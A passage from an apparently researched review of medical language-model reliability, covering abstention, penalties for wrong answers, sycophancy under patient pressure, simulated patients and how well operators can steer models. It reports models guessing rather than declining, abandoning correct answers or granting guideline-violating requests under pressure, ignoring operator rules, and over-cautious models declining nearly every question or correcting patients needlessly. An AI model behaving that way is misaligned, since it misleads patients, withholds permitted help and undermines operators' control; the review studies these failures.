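| Stricter independent clinician | 52% | 46% |
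| Majority of the three doctors | 54% | 50% |

Even by the stricter clinician's count, the models expressed suitable doubt in about half of their replies. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in only about a quarter of the JAMA cases in CLEAR, and GPT-4.1 never abstained in MedAbstain. A model's failure to abstain on such questions is therefore weak evidence that it would hide its doubts from a patient, though the comparison is rough because the models and cases also differ. If the stricter clinician is right, about half the replies were still more definite than the facts allowed.

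The choice of judge affects the results as much as the choice of model. The two independent clinicians differed by 18 percentage points on the same replies, so there is no settled standard for how much doubt is enough. The AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician and tended to favour models from their own company. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 points, enough to change which model looked most careful.

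Deleting half a message is also a crude way to remove information. The 50 replies came from 33 shortened messages. Of these, 14 could still be answered and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. In 24 of the 33, the cut fell in the middle of a word, an obvious sign that something was missing. Real patients omit information without such a sign, and they can also add details later, which can change whether a model keeps declining.

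The four models in this test were newer than those in MedAbstain, CLEAR and the pain study, but none was among the leading models of late 2026. The newer models in Yang and Wu's small experiment often differed on when to answer, so it is unclear whether the latest models still have the problem.

### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Developers train many language models on questions whose answers a program can check. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. "I don't know" also gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher average reward than abstaining. Training on human preferences can have a similar effect if people rate abstentions as unhelpful.

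Exam scores create the same incentive to answer rather than decline. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another gets 72 right and 6 wrong and declines 22. The first has the higher accuracy but makes 14 more mistakes. If the exam deducted a mark for each mistake, the first would score 60 and the second 66.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, put such a penalty into training. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering is then worthwhile only if

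p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ = 4, the threshold is 80%, as in Chow's rule with c = 0.2, and with λ = 100 it is about 99%.

In the first test, the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which went up to 100 points. Eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, received questions from MedQA and two other sets. They typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. A model that always answers and is right 90% of the time would average 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question under the highest penalty, and would do much better by abstaining.

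Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override behavior learned in training. But overconfidence could produce the same result. A model that assigns 99.5% confidence to every answer is following the rule correctly when it answers, so the fault is in its calibration.

### What penalties for wrong answers do to useful ones

Changing the reward during training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard school maths problems with different penalties.

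| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

An error penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but lost almost 25 points of right answers, or about seven right answers for each error avoided. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if an error is more than about seven times as bad as a right answer is good. With a still higher penalty, a model may stop answering altogether, as one trained with a penalty of 20 did on a set of logic puzzles.

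Mohamadi and colleagues report the same trade-off with MedMCQA questions, and it carried over to MedQA questions that the model had not trained on. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for a similar experiment that rewarded the answer "I don't know" on MedMCQA. With one setting of the reward, Qwen3-4B declined 41% of all questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the total, and its correct answers fell from as much as 67.5% to 48.7%. If it had declined at random, about 19% would still have been wrong, so it had learned something about which questions to avoid.

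The same reward made another small model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question. The method also failed on open-ended questions, because the models rarely answered "I don't know" at the start and training had little to reinforce. This seriously limits its use in chatbots, since patients don't supply a list of options.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by training a model to explain what information is missing. Unlike a bare "I don't know", a request for a missing test result gives a patient something to act on. In one medical example, other models assumed details that nobody had stated and chose a diagnosis, while the trained model pointed out that they were missing and declined.

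Training with a given penalty fixes one balance between errors and refusals, so a hospital that wants a stricter standard for chest pain than for rashes would need two models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but changing the penalty had only a weak effect on the model's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a later method for training one model to follow a stated confidence target, and reports fine control over the target with little loss of general ability.

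## How reliability changes during a conversation

When a fact is missing, a doctor would usually ask for it rather than decline to answer. A conversation lets a model do the same, but it can also make the model less reliable in two ways. The model may receive incomplete or false information and reason from it to a wrong answer, or it may abandon a right answer when somebody disagrees. Better questions and outside checks can help with missing or false facts, but they do little to stop a model from giving in to disagreement, because it already had what it needed to answer correctly.

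### Asking for missing facts

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions into consultations. The model playing the doctor was given the question and its answer options, but the only patient details it had were age, sex and main complaint. It could then answer or ask a question of a simulated patient, played by GPT-3.5 with access to the full record. The table shows accuracy under four conditions.

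| Model | All facts given | First facts only, no questions | Free to ask questions | Free to ask, with a confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7% | 54.5% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 68.1% | 52.0% | 33.0% | 45.8% |

Letting the models ask questions barely helped GPT-4 and made the other three worse. In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked about things the record didn't contain. It also had trouble using the answers it got. Deleting the repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

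The confidence check worked better. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, explaining each rating, and it kept asking questions until the average was high enough. This closed a little under half of the gap between GPT-4's accuracy when given only the first facts and its accuracy when given all of them. The researchers reported the result for the best of several confidence thresholds, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

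These models are now old, and newer ones ask many more questions. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 9 to 18 turns before giving a diagnosis. With a cooperative patient, they diagnosed 69% to 91% of cases correctly.

### Patients who withhold or invent symptoms

Luo and colleagues tested which difficult patient behaviours most reduce the accuracy of AI models playing the doctor. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in 85 practice cases of the sort used to examine medical students. It followed a script for each case that set one or two difficult behaviours at a mild or severe level and kept the patient otherwise cooperative. With 17 combinations and five models playing the doctor, this gave 7,225 conversations. The table shows accuracy for the severe behaviours, averaged over the five models.

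| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 |
| Domineering | 70.6% | −8.2 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Denies problems | 68.5% | −10.3 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 |
| Withholds and denies | 60.0% | −18.8 |
| Invents and is incoherent | 40.9% | −37.9 |
| Invents and withholds | 40.2% | −38.6 |
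| Invents and denies | 37.4% | −41.4 |

Inventing symptoms reduced accuracy the most and was the only patient behaviour that significantly reduced it for all five models. The milder version, in which patients occasionally contradicted themselves, lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 60.0% when patients invented symptoms, and GPT-5.4 became the most accurate.

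Invention also made other behaviours more harmful. If two behaviours act independently, the expected accuracy for the pair is

accuracy with A × accuracy with B / accuracy with a cooperative patient

For inventing and withholding together, the expected score is 56.5% × 68.9% / 78.8%, or about 49%, but the models scored 40%. For withholding and denying, the models scored 60%, as expected. The models did worse than expected on all three pairs that included inventing, but not clearly worse on any of the three pairs without it.

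One patient had a harmless form of vertigo triggered by changes of position. All five models diagnosed the vertigo when the patient only invented symptoms or only withheld facts. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The patient had withheld facts that pointed to vertigo, such as how short the episode was, and invented symptoms that suggested a problem in the brain.

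A good doctor might have made the same mistake. The models could not examine the patient or order tests, and no doctors took part for comparison, so the drop partly measures how convincing the lies were.

Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning can make up for withheld facts but not for invented ones. Models that asked more questions did recover more facts from the most guarded patients, but this didn't consistently protect their diagnoses. When patients withheld facts, DeepSeek V3.2, which asked the most questions, lost 11.7 points, while Qwen 3.5 Plus asked about a third fewer and lost 5.9.

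Asking questions can also sometimes lead a model to the right diagnosis when a patient's story is invented. One patient had a dangerous reaction to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, but described a headache and stiff neck that suggested meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned of the haloperidol and made the right diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never asked about medication. This is only one case, but a fixed list of questions about medication and past illness would be easy to add. A hospital could also give the model the patient's prescription record, which doesn't depend on the patient's account.

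### Contradictions in ordinary consultations

Many patients contradict themselves or misremember, though few deliberately invent an illness. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched existing records of real and role-played consultations for such moments. Their benchmark, CPB-Bench, has 692 dialogues, 595 in Chinese and the rest in English. In each, the patient gives contradictory information, states a medical falsehood, proposes a diagnosis or resists care. In one, a parent reports adding a little millet porridge to a baby's diet and then says the baby has had no new foods.

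Each model read the dialogue up to the difficult statement and wrote the doctor's next reply. A reply failed if, for example, it relied on one half of a contradiction without resolving it. GPT-4o flagged possible failures and people checked them. The 11 models failed in 189 of 7,612 replies (2.5%). GPT-5 failed twice and Llama-3.1-8B failed 68 times. Contradictions caused 100 of the 189 failures, although only 91 of the 692 dialogues contained one.

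The low overall rate is reassuring, but it may be an underestimate, since people checked only a sample of the replies that GPT-4o passed. It is also weak evidence about rare and dangerous statements. In one of the original dialogues, a patient with diabetes reports a blood sugar of 800, far above normal, and says it is under control. Li and colleagues edited 50 dialogues to include similar abnormal readings. GPT-4o-mini failed to question 30 of them, GPT-4 failed to question 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed two.

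Models rarely recovered from a bad first reply. When a simulated patient continued the 189 conversations that had started with one, the models corrected themselves in four. The simulated patient may never have raised the issue again, but real patients often don't either.

The researchers then tried four changes to the prompt. They also tested each on 352 ordinary dialogues to see whether models began to correct patients who had said nothing wrong. The totals below cover all 11 models.

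| Change to the prompt | Failures with difficult statements | Unnecessary corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 21 |
| Reason step by step | 299 | 51 |
| Review a draft before replying | 212 | 128 |
| Assess the patient's statement first | 102 | 343 |
| List the four mistakes to avoid | 66 | 456 |

The two prompt changes that prevented the most failures also produced the most needless corrections. This pattern is clear even though GPT-4o alone scored the comparison and people had upheld only about three-quarters of the failures it flagged with the original prompt.

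Whether this is a good trade depends on how often patients say something that needs correcting. If they do so in 100 of every 1,000 messages, listing the four mistakes would reduce failures from about 3 to 1 and raise unnecessary corrections from about 5 to 106, which is roughly 40 needless corrections for each failure avoided. That could be worthwhile if the failure means ignoring a blood sugar of 800 and the correction is a polite question, but not if patients stopped listening, as staff do with false alarms. The balance also differs between models. For GPT-5, the same instruction reduced failures from three to one and raised unnecessary corrections from one to six.

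### Presenting the options one at a time

A model may also have all the facts and answer correctly, but then change its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using a method they call stick-or-switch. The study comes from the same team as CLEAR and uses the same three question sets and 17 models.

The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the researchers offer another wrong answer and ask it to stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out. In a second version, "None of the above" replaces the right answer, so the model should keep choosing it.

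On MedQA, average accuracy fell 16.4 points, from 57.4% when all the options were shown together to 41.0% when they were shown one at a time. The researchers report a 32.4-point drop for abstention and call the loss a "conversation tax".

The measure can only fall as the conversation goes on, because one switch ends it and the model has no chance to change back. If a model holds firm 95% of the time at each turn, it survives three turns with a probability of

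0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

A model that guesses at random gets 25% of four-option questions right when it sees all the options together. When it sees them one at a time, it has to guess correctly three times in a row, with a 50% chance each time, so it gets only 12.5% right. Its score halves even though nobody has pressured it to change its answer.

The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 all ended at about 13% on MedMCQA and the JAMA cases and 6% on MedQA, close to the chance of correctly calling three coin tosses in a row (12.5%) and four (6.25%). These models had scored between 54% and 70% when given all the options together, so they may have misunderstood the stick-or-switch prompt, or the software may have misread their replies. Without them, the average drop on MedQA is 7.6 points instead of 16.4. GPT-5.2 lost less than one point, GPT-4o lost 5.5 and Llama-3.1 70B lost 17.2.

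The abstention figure has a more serious problem because its baseline is the models' accuracy when the right answer was available, rather than how often they rejected a full list of wrong answers. CLEAR measured that rejection rate, which allows a fairer comparison for the JAMA cases.

| Model | Accuracy, options together | Rejected all wrong options, shown together | Rejected all wrong options, one at a time |
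|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.2's abstention on these cases fell by less than two points from its earlier rejection rate, although Guo and colleagues report a fall of 29.5 points. Most of the reported loss was there before the conversation began, because the model was already poor at rejecting a list of wrong answers. GPT-4o did lose about ten points, so the effect is real for some models.

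It is also unclear whether this is sycophancy, which means moving towards a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy, because the user expressed no belief and the prompt only asked the model to consider another option. Many of these models are better described as inconsistent. *MedPRESS* (2026) applies repeated pressure from a patient over five turns and records the turn at which a model gives in.

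### Suggestions and misleading context

In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave five models from that year all 1,273 MedQA test questions and challenged each answer with one of three kinds of message. The first neutrally asked the model to check its work. The second directly suggested a wrong answer, for example by reporting that a senior clinician favoured it. The third added a passage of medical text, which usually supported a wrong answer or cast doubt on the right one.

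| Model | First answer | After a neutral check | After a wrong suggestion | After added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% |

Added passages of context lowered every model's accuracy more than direct suggestions did. Direct suggestions barely affected the two GPT models, but the passages reduced their accuracy by a third or more. Both lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which also fell to 69.6% when the user only asked it to find and remove unsupported assumptions. The same request barely affected GPT-4.1.

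In the most harmful message, the user presented a passage as relevant information they had found and asked the model to reconsider. This message reduced Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.5% and GPT-4.1 to 47.8%. Many clinical tools search for documents and add them to the prompt, so a search that returned an accurate passage about the wrong disease could have a similar effect.

However, the comparison favoured direct suggestions because most of them came with a warning to review the question independently or to check whether the suggestion applied, and the passages did not. Wording clearly mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.9% instead of 13.5% when the researchers presented the same kind of passage as additional context to consider. A passage also gives reasons, and a doctor would rightly pay more attention to those than to a suggested letter alone.

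The researchers didn't test the passages in the first message, so the experiment can't establish whether they were harmful because they came late in the conversation. Direct suggestions allow a rough comparison, because an earlier set put misleading suggestions in the question itself. With that set, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 92.1%. So timing may matter a lot for Claude and little for GPT-4.1, although the wording of the suggestions also differed.

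Two challenges in a row usually did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. In 85% of the combinations tested, models lost fewer questions to the two challenges together than they lost to at least one of them alone. Some models recovered when the second challenge came.

### Who objects, when, and with what evidence

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tried to separate these influences in an experiment with 1.2 million trials. They took 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of health questions with answers from US government websites, and wrote a false claim for each. A user made the claim either in the first message or after the model had answered. The researchers also varied the user's stated role, the evidence for the claim, and whether the system prompt contained the correct answer. Five open models answered each version ten times.

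The table shows how often the models gave in to the false claim.

| | Claim in the first message | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.53% | 6.99% |
| No evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several invented sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

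Models gave in 2.8 times as often when the claim followed their own answer as when it appeared in the first message. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. When the claim followed an answer, a reply counted as sycophantic if it endorsed the claim or substantially backed away from the correct position. When the claim was in the first message, a reply counted only if its answer was wrong and matched the claim. A heavily hedged reply could therefore count as sycophantic in the first case but not in the second. However, the trials with a later challenge included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which should have made it easier to resist the claim.

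Adding invented evidence to a claim made it more persuasive in the first message but less persuasive after the model had answered. The researchers suggest that a model which has already answered can spend its second turn examining the evidence. In the two models whose written reasoning they analysed, sentences about the user's claim and credibility made up 24% of the reasoning after a challenge and 18% when the claim was in the first message.

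The models may also have reacted to the wording. The user asked whether the model was sure of its previous answer when offering no evidence, but asked it to reconsider when offering evidence, and "Are you sure?" may have a stronger effect. The effect of evidence also varied between models. One invented source raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 7.9% to 12.6% but lowered Mistral-Small-24B's from 14.8% to 4.6%.

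The effect of role is also hard to isolate because the prompts differed in confidence. The layperson had read the claim online, while the physician stated it with professional certainty. Still, anyone can type that they are a physician, and a false claim made with that role and certainty succeeded nearly twice as often as the layperson's version.

Supplying the correct answer in the system prompt only slightly reduced how often models gave in after a challenge, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

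After a challenge, the rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, but it varied even more between questions. A question one standard deviation more prone to sycophantic replies than average had about 16 times the odds of receiving one, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation more prone than average. Questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk had the highest rate, at 16.6% across all trials, while the other categories ranged from 1.8% to 5.5%. The same model could therefore appear more or less sycophantic depending on which questions a benchmark includes. The 1.2 million trials are also less informative than their number suggests, because they repeat the same 500 questions and five models.

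SycEval, an earlier experiment by Fanous and colleagues (2025), found the opposite effect of timing. It tested three commercial models on mathematics and MedQuAD questions and found more sycophancy when the claim came first, as Ping and colleagues report. But SycEval used a different measure, counting any change in correctness as sycophancy, even from wrong to right (*FIGS*, 2026). According to *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SycEval's often-quoted overall rate is 58.19%, but models moved from right to wrong in only 14.66% of cases. About three-quarters of the changes counted as sycophancy therefore improved the answer.

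The two experiments also set up the early claim differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses SycEval's method, describes a fresh conversation in which the user's objection comes before the question. That conversation omits the model's earlier answer, but the scoring still compares the new answer with it. A model that answers a hard question differently each time could therefore appear sycophantic by chance. Ping and colleagues scored whether the model adopted a particular false claim, which is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy. Their result better indicates how often open models abandon a correct medical answer, but it doesn't establish whether late challenges are worse for commercial models.

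### Patients who insist on a treatment

In *SycoEval-EM*, a simulated patient pressed a model playing the doctor for something that medical guidelines advise against: opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for sinusitis that was probably viral, or a CT scan for a migraine. The patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a study, throughout ten exchanges. The model's instructions included the relevant guideline. Peng and colleagues ran 75 conversations with each of 19 models in October 2025.

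Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never agreed to the request, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed every time. Models agreed to 44% of requests for a scan, 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 13 of 25 conversations, which a hospital that tested it only on opioids would have missed.

The patient's tactic made almost no difference, with success rates between 35% and 39%. Differences between models mattered much more, accounting for about 64% of the variation that tactic and type of request left unexplained. Ping and colleagues found that questions matter more than models, but each experiment was better suited to detecting the kind of variation it found. Peng and colleagues used 19 very different models and only three requests, while Ping and colleagues used five models and 500 questions.

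The two perfect scores show that a model can follow a guideline under sustained pressure. They don't prove that it never gives in, since a model with a true failure rate of almost 5% could still have no failures in 75 conversations. They also don't show good judgement, because the patient was wrong every time and a model that refused every request would have scored just as well. The sinusitis patient had been ill for eight days, and the guideline allows antibiotics when symptoms last ten days or more. Adding a patient who had been ill for 12 days would show whether a model was applying the guideline or simply refusing.

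### Simulated patients and AI judges

Most of these experiments used a language model to play the patient, and the choice of model can change the result. Before running MedDialBench, Luo and colleagues gave four candidate patient models a script with nine difficult behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two. With GPT-5.1 as the patient, the models playing the doctor would probably have looked much more robust. The patient model in *MEDIQ* instead said too much. With no special instructions, only 56% of its statements matched the patient's record. Making it select facts from a list raised this to 89%, so the models being tested still received some false information.

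Simulated patients also differ from real ones in ways that a script may not correct. The incoherent patients in MedDialBench talked at length and revealed slightly more than cooperative ones, which may be why their incoherence did not make diagnosis worse. A confused person who gives short answers could be much harder to diagnose. Real patients may also give up after one refusal instead of arguing for ten exchanges. Bean and colleagues found that people can receive good information from a model and still leave it out of their final answer, a problem that tests with simulated patients can't reveal.

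AI judges seem dependable when the question is simple. Two physicians reviewed 95 conversations from *SycoEval-EM*, and their decisions on whether the doctor had agreed to the request nearly always matched those of a panel of three models. Cohen's kappa was 0.96 for one physician and 0.94 for the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the physicians thought the doctor had avoided the request in 5% and 11% of the conversations, while the panel found no such cases.

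Judging why a model went wrong is harder still. In MedDialBench, two AI judges agreed well on whether a diagnosis was correct (0.88) but only moderately on whether false information had caused the mistake (0.47). In Ping and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B judged every reply, including its own, and had the lowest sycophancy score of any model. It agreed well with human judges on a sample of 480 replies (0.87), so its low score is probably not just the result of bias towards its own replies, but a second judge would have removed the doubt.

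None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest models tested were those in MedDialBench, and most of the tests of disagreement used models from 2025 or earlier. Models differed so much that it would be unwise to assume newer ones either still have the problem or have solved it.

### When changing an answer is right

In many of these tests the user is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answers would score very well. In a clinic, an objection can be useful evidence. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A specialist checks its answers and objects to 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. When the specialist objects, the model is right only 9 times in 17, or 53%, so it should recheck its answer. Now suppose an anxious patient objects to one answer in five, whether it is right or wrong. The patient objects to 18 right answers and 2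 wrong ones, so the model is still right 90% of the time when the patient objects, and the objection is no reason to change the answer.

The model usually can't determine how reliable its user is, and a claimed job title is weak evidence. It can still examine what the user has said. It has good reason to reconsider its answer if the user reports a new symptom or test result, but not if the user only repeats the same claim more forcefully.

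A fair test should therefore include good suggestions as well as bad ones. Guo and colleagues did this in a two-turn version of stick-or-switch. After a model rejected a wrong answer by choosing "None of the above", they offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often models accepted each.

| Model | MedQA: right answer | MedQA: wrong answer | JAMA: right answer | JAMA: wrong answer |
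|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 4% | 93% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 15% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92% | 39% | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48% | 49% | 47% | 47% |

On MedQA, the models accepted an average of 66% of right suggestions and 36% of wrong ones. Guo and colleagues write that most models tended towards "blind switching", in which they accept right and wrong suggestions equally often, but that describes Qwen3 32B and not the average model. GPT-5.2 was much better than average at telling right suggestions from wrong ones on MedQA. On the harder JAMA cases it accepted right suggestions as often as it had on MedQA, but it also accepted one in five wrong ones, so its MedQA results alone would have overstated this ability.

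## Whether clinicians and operators can set and correct a model's behaviour

Accepting a good correction is one part of controllability. The people who need to control a model are the clinicians who use it and its operator, the hospital or company that deploys it and writes its standing instructions. Controllability has at least five parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

- following a standing instruction throughout a long conversation
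- staying within the tasks that the operator permits
- trading one kind of error against another, or errors against refusals, in the proportion the operator asks for
- behaving the same way after somebody rewords an instruction or updates the model
- accepting a valid correction and resisting a mistaken one

### Keeping to instructions in a long conversation

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 400 medical conversations, which averaged 22 turns and had at most 52. Language models drafted the conversations, and about 20 medical graduates edited them. The last message in each conversation tests the model. In some, the model's earlier replies have broken the operator's rules, and it has to start following those rules again. In others, the user asks for something the rules forbid, or contradicts the record, for example by reporting diarrhoea three or four times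 a day after an earlier note of seven or eight. The table shows how often four of the models passed, according to human judges.

| Model | Returns to the rules after lapses (41 cases) | Keeps to its limits (63) | Queries unclear or wrong statements (98) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 39% | 52% | 51% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 68% | 29% | 48% |
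| GPT-4o | 22% | 35% | 22% | 32% |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 17 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to its limits better than GPT-5 but was much worse at questioning doubtful statements. An operator who chose by overall score could therefore pick the wrong model for a tightly restricted service.

The lapses in the first column may occur because language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so one reply in the wrong format makes another more likely. Text in the wrong format can also come from search tools, which often paste older material into a conversation.

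The researchers kept questions that several models had failed, so these pass rates don't estimate how often models break instructions in ordinary use. The failures also differ in seriousness. A medical assistant that recommends fun games breaks its rules without doing harm, but one that confuses the details of two patients discussed in the same conversation could hurt someone. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

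### Telling a model what an error costs

Once someone has set the penalties, Chow's rule determines when a system should decline to answer. An operator can write the penalties into a language model's prompt, but the model may not apply them.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this with the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used on ChatGPT Health. They told each model how many times worse it was to miss an emergency than to send somebody to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is r times as bad, the model should refer a patient when

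chance of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r)

With r = 10 the threshold is 9%, and with r = 0.1 it is 91%. The researchers checked which threshold a model was actually using by asking it for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for a decision in another. If a model refers every patient for whom it puts that probability above 20% and none below, it is behaving as if r were 4, regardless of its instructions.

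GPT-5.4 followed the stated priorities closely at every reasoning level. GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek V4 models followed them closely over most of the range when they reasoned first, but barely responded to them with reasoning off or at its minimum. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme.

Yamin and colleagues argue that much of the under-triage by ChatGPT Health came from an unstated priority rather than poor medical judgement. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the patients well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of clear emergencies it caught by roughly 50%. Unnecessary referrals did not rise, which doesn't quite fit the argument, because lowering a threshold normally adds false alarms. Part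 of the gain may have come from the model acting more consistently on its own estimates. The clear emergencies are also all variations on the same four vignettes.

A model can follow the stated ratio perfectly and still not give the hospital the trade-off it wanted. The test compares the model's decisions with its own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most of the models. If a model gives patients an 8% chance of an emergency when the true chance is 30%, a model that follows r = 10 will leave them at home. The researchers suggest having clinicians review a sample of local cases, finding the threshold that works best on them, and applying it in software outside the model. This can work despite poor calibration, as long as the model ranks patients well by risk and a given probability continues to correspond to the same actual risk.

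The results are harder to reconcile with those of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose 11 models almost never declined an exam question, even when a wrong answer would lose 100 points. The models in the triage test were mostly newer, which may explain some of the difference. They also chose between two answers, whereas the exam models chose between answering and declining. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an operator who has seen a model adjust its referrals shouldn't assume that it will also adjust how often it declines to answer.

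A controllable model should also guess more when the penalty for a mistake is small. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests this by varying the points for right and wrong answers, while refusing always scores zero. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, answering raises the expected score only if the model has at least an 89% chance of being right. When a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, that threshold drops to 11%, so even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile. A model that always refuses when unsure would pass under the first scoring scheme but fail under the second.

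Training changes how readily a model declines to answer more than prompting does. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA questions with a stated penalty for errors. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 5, the share of questions it declined fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have risen. They then trained separate copies of the model with different penalties.

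| Penalty in training | Confidence needed | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: right when answering | MedQA: answered | MedQA: right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |

A copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined to answer over 99% of the questions in both sets, so the range of useful penalties was narrow for a model that could answer only half the questions correctly.

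Changing the setting means switching to a copy of the model trained with a different penalty. When the researchers instead trained one model on maths problems with the penalty written in its prompt, the share it declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between separately trained copies. An operator could keep several copies, send each question to the most cautious one first, and pass any it declines to the next. On the maths problems, a chain that stopped before the copy trained without a penalty got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined the rest. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 did about as well alone, so the advantage of the chain is that the operator can choose where it stops.

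### Rewording, roles and reasoning length

An operator who improves the wording of a prompt doesn't expect the model's medical answers to change. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, put 600 questions to five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each question was worded in five ways, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a practising physician.

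On the MedMCQA questions, Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings of a question 57% of the time, but its most common answer was right only 44% of the time. Llama 3.2 was less consistent (39%) but more accurate (56%). Consistency gives hospitals the predictability they need, but a consistent model can still give wrong answers.

In Hariprasad's tests, playing a role cut Phi-3 Mini's score on MedQA from 44.5% to 26.5% but raised Llama 3.2's score on questions about research abstracts from 59.5% to 65%. Hariprasad still concludes that playing a role always lowers accuracy and that healthcare applications should avoid it. The models could write only ten tokens, so a model that began its reply in character might have run out of space before answering. In that case, a lower score would reflect the token limit more than the role. Meditron-7B, which had extra medical training but no training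 in following instructions, gave no usable answer to 99% of the prompts about research abstracts.

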